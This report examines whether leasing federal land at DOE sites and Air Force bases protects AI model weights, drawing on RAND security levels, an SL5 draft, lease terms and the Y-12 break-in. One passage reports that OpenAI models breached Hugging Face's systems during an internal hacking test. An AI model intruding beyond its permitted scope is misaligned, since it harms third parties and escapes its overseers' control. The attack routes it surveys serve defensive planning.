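# Does Placing AI Data Centers on Secure Government Land Protect Model Weights?

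## What is being protected, from whom, and on what kind of federal site

Governments have begun to lease land at nuclear sites and military bases to companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of these projects often call the land secure, partly meaning that the site will protect the AI model inside it, especially its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Weight theft means copying them without the owner's permission, whether by climbing the fence, logging in from another continent, bribing an engineer, tampering with a server before it ships, or stealing a second copy kept in an ordinary building elsewhere.

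### The weights and their size

Today's large AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, and training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network gives useful answers. The final numbers are the model's weights. Because weights are data, a thief can copy them perfectly without removing the original, and the owner may not notice.

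The size of a model's weights is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which keeps more precision. Sending one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and about three months at one megabit per second.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND that supplies most of the vocabulary for this subject, puts the size of leading models in the range of terabytes. It treats this size as a help to the defender, because large files make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is true when a thief has to use a slow or well-watched network connection, but much less so when the thief is in the server room, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

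Weights are worth stealing because a single file holds the results of expensive training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including data and research. A thief avoids all of these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

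A developer also cannot enforce its rules on a stolen copy of its model, because it cannot recall the copy, monitor its use or cut off users. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes theft as taking the model entirely out of its developer's control, after which an adversary can fine-tune it (train it a little further) until its safety measures are gone.

AI companies have other secrets worth stealing besides model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge behind the models, which a person can pass on in conversation. An organization can gather its weights onto a few guarded servers, but it cannot do that with what its researchers know. The choice of building should therefore matter most for protecting weights, and a secure site that cannot protect them is unlikely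 to protect much else of value to an AI company.

### Attackers and security levels

Whether a site is secure depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attacker it should withstand.

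| Attacker | Effort behind one operation | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic attempts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with less money and real access | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
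| OC4: leading state groups, standard operations | 100 people, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: the most capable states, top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most such operations |

RAND's researchers deliberately used weaker wording at the bottom of the table. They wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Their experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

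A security level applies to a whole system, so a piece of land cannot be "SL4" by itself. RAND's suggested measures for SL4 include guards and a ban on devices near the weights, but also hardware limits on how fast data can leave, testing of employees' integrity and audits of the code on every device. At best, the land supplies some of the physical measures.

### Thirty-eight ways in, five routes

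RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine technical categories. Most of the 38 have succeeded against real organizations, though not necessarily against AI companies. For judging a site it is more useful to sort them by where the defense has to stand, which gives five routes:

- Physical access covers nine vectors. They include break-ins, planted devices, wiretaps and side-channel attacks, which pick up a machine's electrical or radio emissions. At the far end are an armed raid and a military takeover.
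- Remote intrusion covers 17, nearly half the list: software flaws, stolen passwords, badly configured systems, and attacks through the model's own public interface.
- Insiders account for six. An insider is a person with authorized access who steals, or whom someone else bribes, pressures or tricks into helping. Placing an agent among the job applicants belongs here too.
- The supply chain accounts for five. A supply-chain attack is tampering with hardware, software or buildings before or while they reach the target, and RAND's list adds vendors who hold sensitive information.
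- Copies held elsewhere are a single vector: an additional, less secure copy of the same data.

A few vectors could fit under two headings. RAND's researchers grouped social engineering, the tricking of staff, with stolen passwords, but it counts as an insider route above because it targets people with access. One of the nine vectors in the physical group is physical access to devices in other locations, such as a laptop in a hotel room, which no gate at the data center can prevent.

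The counts don't measure danger. RAND used the single vector about extra copies to explain why strength on one route does not make up for weakness on another. If a less secure copy of the weights exists, a thief can take that one, however well the site defends against the other 37 vectors.

Its researchers also collected cases in which the attack began far from the protected system. The breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had published a fix more than two years earlier.

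### The draft standard for Security Level 5

RAND's levels describe what a defender should achieve but only outline how to do it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to work out the details of the top level, SL5. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force's first result is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1) dated March 2026.

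The draft is a voluntary proposal and is expected to be revised heavily. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security controls. It focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware, so that a company could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if it chose to.

The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, an effort comparable to 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of public knowledge. They work for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues assume the target is a company close to automating AI research, which might earn more by using its best models for in-house research than from sales to customers. A state would have strong reasons to steal such a model or to stop a rival from having it.

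The design puts the weights in a weight enclave, a small, isolated part of the network that runs only approved software. The surrounding network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave has to sit inside a single physical facility, so location matters to the design. Thiergart and colleagues write that physical security "forms the foundation for all other SL5 protections." This is about the strongest support for secure land in the technical literature. But the same draft also sets requirements for networks, machines, staff and suppliers, and an attacker with a billion dollars will look for whichever one the builder neglected.

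RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for an SL5 facility for inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. The design relies on strict partitions and on data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Its drawbacks include limited connectivity and fixed software, which most commercial providers would find hard to accept.

### The record of known thefts

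The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. It noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

That finding needs qualifying, because RAND's researchers had already counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. These involved Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues distinguish theft from leakage, but both leaks count under the broader definition, which covers any copying without the owner's permission. In each case the leaked copy was one the developer had already shared with outsiders, so a fence around the developer's own data center would not have prevented the leak.

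The year 2026 has brought suspected thefts and related incidents, but apparently no confirmed theft of model weights. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, disclosed a breach in July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, by the security vendor ThreatDown, the breach affected internal datasets and service credentials, which would not be weight theft. OpenAI confirmed that its own models had caused the incident during an internal test of their hacking ability, so remote intrusion no longer needs a person to carry out every step.

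In September, US agencies warned about distillation, in which a firm sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. They accused six China-based firms of using it to extract capabilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because the resulting model can resemble the original. Distillation does not copy the weights, so it is not weight theft as defined here, and the location of the servers does not affect it.

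Then in November an anonymous Hugging Face account, burner22, posted in *numbat* what it described as part of an Anthropic model, taken in the middle of training. The account claimed about 14 trillion weights in 7.7 terabytes, but its file list includes only the first of 772 pieces. The claim is unverified, and a hoaxer could also produce a plausible size and a tidy file layout.

The nearly empty record of thefts is only a little reassuring. RAND noted that the most persistent intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, careful thefts would also leave a nearly empty record.

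### Three kinds of federal site

A large government reservation can contain very different places within a short drive of each other. Much of the confusion about "secure government land" comes from assuming that one of these places has the security that another is known for.

A leased federal parcel is government-owned land rented to a private company that builds and runs its own data center there. Unless the lease provides otherwise, the company hires the guards, chooses the staff and suppliers, and connects the building to whatever networks its customers need, so the site may differ from an ordinary commercial data center only in who owns the land.

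A controlled laboratory area is the part of a government site behind staffed gates, where guards check visitors and agency security orders apply. A department such as the US Department of Energy uses these orders to set security rules for its sites and contractors. Scientists, maintenance crews and deliveries still come and go, and a computer network inside the gates is not necessarily secret or isolated.

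A classified enclave is a guarded facility with an isolated network that the government has approved for secret information and opened only to people cleared through a government background investigation. A directive called ICD 705 sets the US rules for enclaves that hold the most sensitive intelligence material. It covers wall construction, intrusion alarms, entry control, soundproofing and protection against leaking electronic signals.

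Most of the security people associate with a "nuclear site" or "military base" applies to the classified enclave, while a private AI data center would by default be on a leased parcel outside it. Similar protections can also be built on private land. Thiergart and colleagues borrow from ICD 705 for their SL5 buildings, but they let the company's own security chief approve the facility and replace government clearances with private vetting. A company could build to that draft in an ordinary industrial park, or rent a field beside a weapons laboratory without adopting any of its protections.

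A commercial model can be moved into a classified enclave, but that alone does not secure its weights. A model on an isolated network cannot serve the public online. The developer would normally keep other copies outside the enclave, and a thief would target those.

### The test for a site

A site helps to the extent that it raises the cost of the cheapest route still open. If each of the five routes has a cost to the attacker, the protection of the weights is the smallest of the five:

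protection = min(physical, remote, insider, supply chain, copies elsewhere)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the five routes cost an attacker $3 million, $8 million, $2 million, $20 million and $5 million, in that order. Moving the servers behind a guarded federal perimeter raises the cost of the physical route from $3 million to $30 million. But the attacker can still bribe an insider for $2 million, so the weights are no more expensive to steal.

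Now suppose the company first tightens its controls on staff, so that the insider route costs $15 million. Without the federal site, the cheapest route is the physical one at $3 million. With the site, it is the copy held elsewhere at $5 million, so the perimeter adds $2 million to the attacker's cost. If the company also deletes the outside copy, the cheapest route becomes remote intrusion at $8 million, and the same perimeter adds $5 million. The perimeter's value therefore depends on what the company has done about the other routes.

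In practice these routes overlap. Attackers combine them, and guards who search bags at a gate hinder both a burglar and an insider with a drive in a pocket. The dollar figures also stand in for people, time, skill and the risk of getting caught. RAND warned that a state that already owns the tools spends far less on one more operation than it would on developing them. The scores RAND's experts gave for how feasible each attack vector is for each attacker are therefore a better starting point for a real site than any single price.

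## Check which security rules come with the land

A leased federal parcel has only the security that its lease provides, so judging a site begins with its documents. A US agency usually starts with a solicitation, the public invitation to bid, and attaches standard clauses and a draft lease. Officials often use the word "secure" in these documents, but a provision makes an attack harder only if it requires somebody to do something. A reader should ask who has to act, whether the duty continues after construction, and whether it protects the tenant's servers or the government's own work next door.

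A good example is the Department of Energy's *REQUEST FOR PROPOSAL NO. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which invited companies to build AI data centers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The department (DOE) issued it on September 30, 2025, revised it two weeks later and took proposals until December 1. DOE has since turned the proposals down, at least for now, so nobody is building under these terms. The text is still public, and anyone can check its security terms.

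### Two parcels outside the fence

DOE offered about 245 acres at two sites. Site Area A is 95 acres immediately west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a research campus with more than 7,000 staff and one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Site Area B is up to 150 acres in an industrial park on the grounds of K-25, a wartime plant that enriched uranium for atomic weapons.

The Department of Energy promoted the land partly through its link to the national laboratories. In its press release *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, an official called the offer "more than a ground lease" and a chance to build a partnership with the laboratories. But the department wrote that both parcels have "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions".

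For Site Area A, it added that the land lies outside the laboratory's fenced, access-controlled area and that a state highway cuts through the site. DOE restricts some adjoining land to the west, including patrol roads. A tenant would therefore have been next to a well-protected laboratory without being covered by its protection.

Site Area B is even more exposed. It shares roads with other owners, private land surrounds it, and a museum and a visitor center next door are open to the public every day. Part of the parcel also belongs to a national historical park. Most people guarding something valuable would prefer an inconspicuous building, but DOE presumed that anything built on that part would have to convey the scale of the old plant, which was a mile long, and be "constructed to draw attention".

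The tenant would have paid for its own fence or "boundary demarcation", of a type DOE approved and only where DOE thought one necessary. DOE staff could enter the land during reasonable hours or at any time in an emergency, and the fence could not block unannounced emergency entry. These are ordinary terms for a landlord, but they give site access to people the tenant did not choose, which matters to a tenant protecting weights. A careful tenant would negotiate separate rules for the server rooms, such as an escort for every visitor.

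### The duties that do apply

The most important term for protecting weights is the Security Plan. Every bidder had to submit one covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. DOE expected to refine the plan with the chosen tenant to fit the tenant's activities and the site's needs "based on existing standards". DOE would then review and monitor security for the life of the lease, and could end the lease if it found a serious risk that the tenant could not reduce.

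That is more than most private landlords would ask, and it gives a government reviewer real power over the building. But the tenant writes the first draft of the plan, and DOE named no standard it has to meet. Model weights do not appear in the request. A plan could be as strict as the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, or it could describe only the badge readers and cameras found in any commercial data center. DOE would find it hard to end the lease on a campus that cost tens of billions of dollars, so its power to order changes to the plan probably matters more.

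Security also counted for little in the choice between bidders. DOE ranked five factors:

- The financial return to the government and the bidder's own finances came first, and together outweighed the other three.
- Organization and experience came next.
- The project description and the project plan shared last place, and the Security Plan was one of 17 items in the project plan.

DOE did keep the right to reject a bidder that posed an unacceptable risk under any factor, and it planned to consider willingness to follow site security requirements as part of experience. It could therefore reject a bid over a very poor security plan, but an excellent plan would hardly have helped, so bidders had little reason to offer more than the minimum DOE would accept.

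The other general security terms mostly protect the laboratory from the tenant. Development and construction must follow DOE security requirements, and DOE forbids structures or activities that harm the site's security. A tenant could follow both rules and still run its own servers carelessly, because a badly configured network in a private building rarely endangers the nearby laboratory.

### Ownership and foreign influence

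DOE's most detailed rules cover foreign ownership. A bidder must be organized under US law, have majority domestic ownership and control, and keep a physical place of business in the country. It must disclose the foreign connections of every participant in the project and report changes within 15 business days throughout the lease. DOE reviews each proposal for undue foreign influence, separately from its technical merits, and continues monitoring afterwards. It can require a company or an individual to leave the project, or end the lease, and nobody can appeal its decision.

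"Entities of concern" may not take part at all. US law defines this category using several government lists, including the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies under export restrictions and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

One possible lease clause goes further and would require the tenant to give advance notice of new directors, with their citizenship, and of new debts to lenders in a "foreign country of concern", a legal term that covers China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The tenant would also have to give notice before switching to certain equipment from such a country, including anything that connects to the internet, or giving an entity from there physical or remote access to project equipment after delivery. Notice of access is directly useful for protecting weights, because an attacker could plausibly get into a data center through a maintenance firm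 that logs in from abroad to service a cooling system.

These rules make it harder for a hostile state to own the landlord or supply its machines. They do much less to stop a bribed engineer at a US-owned company. DOE's power to remove individuals could help with such an engineer, but only after the review finds a reason to use it.

The rules also apply most directly to the company that leases the land, which may not own any weights. A property developer can lease the land, build the data center and rent space to an AI company. DOE asked Oak Ridge bidders to describe who would use the data center. According to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, an automated summary of the bidding documents by a contract-tracking service, DOE told bidders that it placed no restrictions on future tenants other than foreign ones. An American AI company might therefore have moved its weights in as a customer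 without showing DOE how it protects them, unless the developer's Security Plan covered customers' servers. Whether the plan covers those servers is one of the first things to look up in a real lease.

### What the standard clauses and the draft lease leave out

DOE attached "possible mandatory clauses", which a tenant might have to accept depending on the negotiations. Besides foreign influence, they cover interference in DOE's work, kickbacks, construction wages, restoration of the land, and the care of wildlife and historic remains. None requires guards, background checks on staff or any protection for computer networks.

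The draft ground lease for Site Area A was a separate document. According to Sweetspot's automated summary, the tenant must comply with security regulations, DOE keeps rights of entry and security, and DOE may end the lease in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changes. The summary doesn't mention guards or staff checks, but it could easily have missed a clause. The duty to comply with "security regulations" could require a lot or almost nothing, depending on which regulations apply to a tenant.

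Because the lease can be ended early, a tenant might have to leave at short notice with copies of the weights still on thousands of drives. DOE's restoration clause covers buildings, utilities, waste and vegetation. A lease meant to protect the weights would also specify who must wipe or destroy the drives, and by when.

These gaps exist partly because of the type of deal. The Department of Energy (DOE) described the request as a real estate transaction, outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases. A company that only rents government land does not take on clauses from that rulebook, as a government supplier would, including some about safeguarding information. DOE also did not commit to buying anything from the project, though it left room for a separate agreement on data or power services. It said it wanted data centers built quickly "to meet commercial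 market needs".

### How security orders reach contractors and tenants

People who call DOE land secure often have DOE's security orders in mind. Whether those orders apply to a company depends on what it has signed.

An order is an instruction from DOE to its own officials. Orders that concern contractors usually have an attachment listing what a contractor has to do, which binds a company once DOE writes it into the company's contract. The company then passes the requirements on to its subcontractors. UT-Battelle, which runs the Oak Ridge laboratory for DOE, works under a contract of this kind. DOE can amend such a contract when it revises an order. The title of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Conformed Prime Contract Through Modification 1293* (2023) suggests that DOE amends this one often.

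A tenant has a lease and no operating contract, so DOE orders apply to it only as far as the lease includes them. The Oak Ridge clauses, for example, would have required the tenant to write a wildfire plan consistent with the site-wide plan under DOE Order 420.1C. A single sentence like this is enough to tie a private company to a DOE order, but DOE wrote no equivalent for any security order.

DOE could still have done so later, because it reserved a broad right to impose whatever requirements it needs to keep a lease in line with the law and DOE policy. The "existing standards" behind the Security Plan could also include a security order. At another site, it would help to check whether the lease itself cites an order by number, specifies which version applies, and includes a rule for what happens when DOE revises or cancels it. Without such a rule, a tenant could spend decades complying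 with an order that DOE has replaced.

A tenant would still encounter the orders in two situations. Its workers have to follow the site's rules whenever they pass through a staffed gate into a controlled laboratory area. If the tenant takes on classified work, the agreement for that work adds its own requirements, including security clearances. Neither set of rules covers a commercial model running in the tenant's own building across the road.

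Executive orders also reach a developer indirectly. A president uses them to direct federal agencies, which then write any resulting duties into solicitations and leases. DOE cited four in the Oak Ridge request:

- Order 14318, on faster permits for data centers
- Order 14179, on American leadership in AI
- Order 14299, on advanced nuclear reactors
- Order 14154, on energy production

It did not cite Executive Order 14141, a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. A tenant should count only the duties that the agency has included in the lease, whatever a president asks of developers in such an order.

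### The Air Force would move the fence

A military base seems like a stronger case because everyone who enters normally passes a guarded gate. In October 2025, the Air Force offered land for AI data centers at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia, and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. It explained the terms in *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*

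One question was whether construction workers and data center operators would have to go through base security every day and undergo background checks. The U.S. Air Force answered that it would make every effort to set up a new perimeter, or "move the fence", so that people could reach the data center without going through the base. They would have to meet the base's security requirements only where that proved infeasible.

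So the Air Force's preferred arrangement takes the data center out of the base's protection. It spares the base from letting thousands of strangers through its gate, and the tenant's electricians don't have to queue there every morning. The parcel is then much like Site Area A at Oak Ridge, private premises beside a guarded site. In the fallback arrangement, every worker passes the base's checks, which should help against both burglars and insiders. Two data centers described as "on an Air Force base" could therefore differ a great deal in security, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to check where the fence is on the final site plan.

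The data centers would also be commercial. Private companies would own, finance and operate them, and the Air Force would receive cash or something of equal value, plus the first claim on power from any dedicated energy source during a grid outage. The Air Force does not require or guarantee any use of the data centers for its own work. If one of its units did become a customer, it would negotiate a separate agreement, and any rules for protecting military data would presumably come from that agreement, not from the land.

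### Where each Energy Department site stands

DOE chose four sites for AI data centers in July 2025 and issued a separate solicitation for each. The law firm Perkins Coie compares their acreage and deadlines in *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. In January 2026 DOE paused all solicitations for AI and energy projects on its land during a review, according to a copy of the official Oak Ridge notice in BidPulsar's *Request for Proposals* (2026). By late August it was concentrating on two sites, one in Kentucky and one in Ohio that was not among the original four. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported that DOE was working to complete and sign leases there and had turned down the Oak Ridge proposals for the time being. A DOE spokesman did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

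| Site | Land in the 2025 solicitation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | DOE selected Brookfield in July 2026; lease in preparation in August |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Not one of the original four | DOE announced the project in March 2026; lease in preparation in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 250 to 450 acres, from tracts of over 3,100 | Proposals due December 2025; general pause in January 2026 |
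| Idaho National Laboratory | 44,000 acres | Applications due November 2025; general pause in January 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres | Proposals due December 2025; DOE turned them down for now |

Paducah matters most now because it has a chosen developer and may hold valuable models. *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026) reported that Brookfield, an investment firm, would build, finance and run a $100 billion complex on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. In the Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project's partners say they expect it to serve "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies". They answer questions about water, noise and electricity bills, but none about security.

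Sweetspot's *COMMERCIAL AI & ENERGY GENERATION INFRASTRUCTURE PROGRAM REQUEST FOR OFFER*, another automated summary, is the best available guide to the security terms. It describes terms much like Oak Ridge's. Bidders needed majority US ownership and had to include security plans. DOE checked for foreign connections in a national security review, separate from its technical review. A DOE office also examines any lease that involves foreign ownership, and the tenant needs written consent before it transfers rights to a company under foreign influence. DOE will provide services at the site if the tenant pays for them. It is worth asking whether those services include guards, which would restore some government protection to the leased land.

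When DOE showed the Paducah land to interested companies in December 2025, it admitted only US citizens with government identification. That rule applied to visitors on a DOE site before any lease existed. The lease will determine who checks the tenant's workers and how. DOE expects about 8,000 construction jobs, according to its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

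As legal authority for the Paducah lease, Perkins Coie cites the general leasing power in the Atomic Energy Act and the Hall Amendment, part of a 1993 defense law. The Hall Amendment lets DOE lease property it no longer needs at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. DOE has often stopped guarding such property closely, so a site's nuclear past is weak evidence of how well it is guarded today.

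You can't tell which security rules apply from the agency's name, either. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, issued the Savannah River request. But the notice, as BidNet Direct reproduces it, describes a lease for designing, financing, building, operating and eventually dismantling a data center and its power supply, the same purpose as at the other sites.

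Leases on these terms will last a long time. For Idaho, DOE expected up to 18 months of development, one or two years of construction and at least ten years of operation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). At Oak Ridge, the proposed term was 20 to 30 years. A security plan written in 2026 could therefore still govern a building in the 2040s, when attackers will have far better tools. DOE's right to reopen the plan during the lease is therefore one of the more valuable terms in the Oak Ridge request, and it is worth checking whether the Paducah and Portsmouth leases contain it.

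### Rules that follow the company

Some rules apply to a company wherever its servers are. Two of the lists behind DOE's ban on entities of concern come from defense authorization acts, the annual laws in which Congress sets military policy. One comes from the act for 1999, and the other, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, comes from the act for 2021. A company stays on the Pentagon's list regardless of what site it rents.

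The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments for security risks. DOE asked Oak Ridge bidders to describe any filing with the committee, but the committee could also examine a foreign stake in an AI company whose servers were on private land. The committee's rules on foreign purchases and leases of real estate near sensitive government sites do depend on location, so federal land may offer slightly more protection against a hostile neighbor. Voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord of September 2026, apply to the companies that make them, wherever their servers are.

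Most of the ownership rules do little to make a server harder to break into, and a well-negotiated Security Plan could do much more. But a lease applies only to one site, while a rule on how the company stores its weights would also cover the copies it keeps elsewhere.

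## Test the physical perimeter

If a lease requires a fence, guards and a staffed gate, their value depends on how soon somebody notices an intruder and how long the guards take to arrive. An operator should know both times, and it is hard to call a site secure if nobody has measured them.

### What guards and walls can stop

A perimeter helps against attackers who need to get a person or a device close to the machines. They might attempt:

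- Break-ins, by anyone from a lone burglar to an armed gang.
- Theft of drives or whole servers. Guards who search people on the way out help here. Encrypting the stored weights helps too, and RAND includes it even at SL1, because a stolen drive is then useless without the key.
- Planting a device during a visit. RAND's example of how cheap this has become is a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.
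- Interception of the radio and electrical signals that computers give off.
- Tampering with a running machine, for instance by fitting hardware that reads its memory.
- Sabotage of the servers, or of the power and cooling they depend on.

Apart from sabotage, these correspond to about eight of RAND's 38 attack vectors. One of the eight is a military takeover, which no company's guards could stop. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical attacks, especially signal interception. Estimates of how much a perimeter helps are therefore rougher than estimates for, say, a software update policy.

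### The intruder's clock

People who design protection for nuclear sites think of a break-in as a race. The intruder needs time to cross the fence, get through the doors and do the job, and the guards need time to reach the same spot. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), which has worked on US nuclear weapons since the 1940s, gives the rule in a set of training slides. In words, it is:

guards' response time < intruder's remaining task time, counted from detection

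Delay counts only from the moment of detection. If an intruder spends ten minutes cutting through a wall without setting off a sensor, those ten minutes don't help the guards. Sandia writes in its slides that "there is no delay without detection". By Sandia's definition, detection happens only when somebody has looked at the video and decided that the alarm is real.

The Pentagon's Unified Facilities Criteria manual *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006) includes an example of how long an intrusion takes. The intruder climbs a fence in 8 to 10 seconds, runs across open ground at 10 feet per second, breaks through an outer door in one to two minutes and a hardened inner door in two to four minutes, then works in the room for three minutes. The total is 8 minutes 39 seconds, which matches the midpoint of each range plus a 600-foot run.

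The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its response times from ICD 705, the US rules for the most sensitive classified enclaves. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if the protected material is accessible outside approved safes, and within 15 minutes if it is in those safes and the room is empty. The table compares both limits with the times for the Pentagon's intruder, assuming that each door sensor goes off when the door opens and an operator confirms the alarm immediately.

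| First confirmed alarm | Time the intruder still needs | Guards arrive in 5 minutes | Guards arrive in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fence | 8 min 39 s | 3 min 39 s to spare | 6 min 21 s too late |
| When the outer door opens | 6 min | 1 min to spare | 9 min too late |
| When the inner door opens | 3 min | 2 min too late | 12 min too late |

Guards who arrive within five minutes can stop this intruder only if the alarm comes early, and a fifteen-minute response is always too late. The 15-minute rule can still be reasonable for material in a good safe, because the safe adds delay. But the weights on a running server aren't in a safe, so the five-minute figure seems right for a data center unless its racks are about as hard to open as a safe.

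If the operator spends a minute checking the camera, a five-minute response takes six, which uses up the spare minute at the outer door. ORNL, the Oak Ridge laboratory, warns in its slides that frequent false alarms make operators more likely to misjudge a real one. It recommends barriers that start delaying the intruder immediately after detection, have no weak link and are strongest around the target. If a barrier is out of service, something else has to take its place.

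Empty land adds little delay. A square parcel of 95 acres, the size of the site offered next to the laboratory, is about 2,000 feet across. Someone could run from the edge to a building in the middle in less than two minutes, and a truck would take much less time. The land helps more by allowing earlier detection, since sensors on a fence a thousand feet out can detect an intruder well before anyone touches a wall.

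Guards also have a few more minutes to stop a thief than a saboteur, because a thief still has to get out with the weights. Copying one terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, so a thief would probably pull out the drives instead, which takes seconds. If the weights on those drives are encrypted, the thief has to find the key or attack a running machine, and both should take far longer. Encryption therefore improves the guards' chances more than another fence would, and it works as well in an industrial park as on government land.

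### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12, a plant in the same town as the two Oak Ridge parcels, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three antiwar activists cut through three fences and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) reported that one of them was an 82-year-old nun. They hung banners, spray-painted messages and hammered on a wall, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press.

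The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month later, found that the sensors had worked. Staff knew at once that several alarms had gone off around the building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.

The officers nearest the intruders did no better. One officer inside the building searched the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for checking alarms, and missed the intruders on screen as they cut through a fence. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance, since crews often came at night without warning. The first officer to drive up took a phone call in the car and noticed the three intruders only when they walked over to surrender. He did not draw a weapon, and he let them take things out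 of their backpacks.

Y-12 had sensors, cameras, fences and armed guards. By Sandia's definition, it still did not detect the intruders until they were at the wall, so a faster patrol car would not have helped much.

The inspector general traced the failures back to decisions that had looked reasonable one at a time:

- A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 rated cameras as less than critical, so repairs could wait. Pantex, a sister plant in Texas, rated them as critical, and the department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours.
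- Technicians who tested equipment checked only that it sent a signal. One security feature had stopped working, and nobody knew when. It would probably have exposed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone.
- Managers covered for broken equipment by sending officers to check alarms in person, and those checks became permanent. A senior official thought that this habit, together with false alarms, had made the guards complacent.
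- Builders dropped a planned barrier around the uranium building before finishing it in 2008. Some officials blamed the budget, and another said the building was strong enough without it.
- One contractor ran the alarms and cameras and another ran the guards. Federal officials believed they could not order repairs as long as somebody had a workaround in place.

Federal assessments had rated the site highly since at least 2010, based partly on the contractors' own evaluations. Two months before the break-in, a separate review found that the site's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders, but that review covered only the alarm system. Most people considered the site one of the most secure places in the country, and its ratings supported that view.

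Within a day of the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical and began repairs, though one repaired camera failed again within days. The site worked on reducing false alarms and started building more barriers around the uranium. The government put the guards and the equipment under one contractor and asked that contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. The guard contractor cancelled plans to cut 70 jobs.

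Other problems lasted longer. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, during a follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of a guard test in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him, a day before guards were due to take it. Officials had to rewrite the test. In a later audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) noted that it had recommended a single system for managing security and access control in 2004. By the time of that audit, Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades and still had no complete system for managing both, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO.

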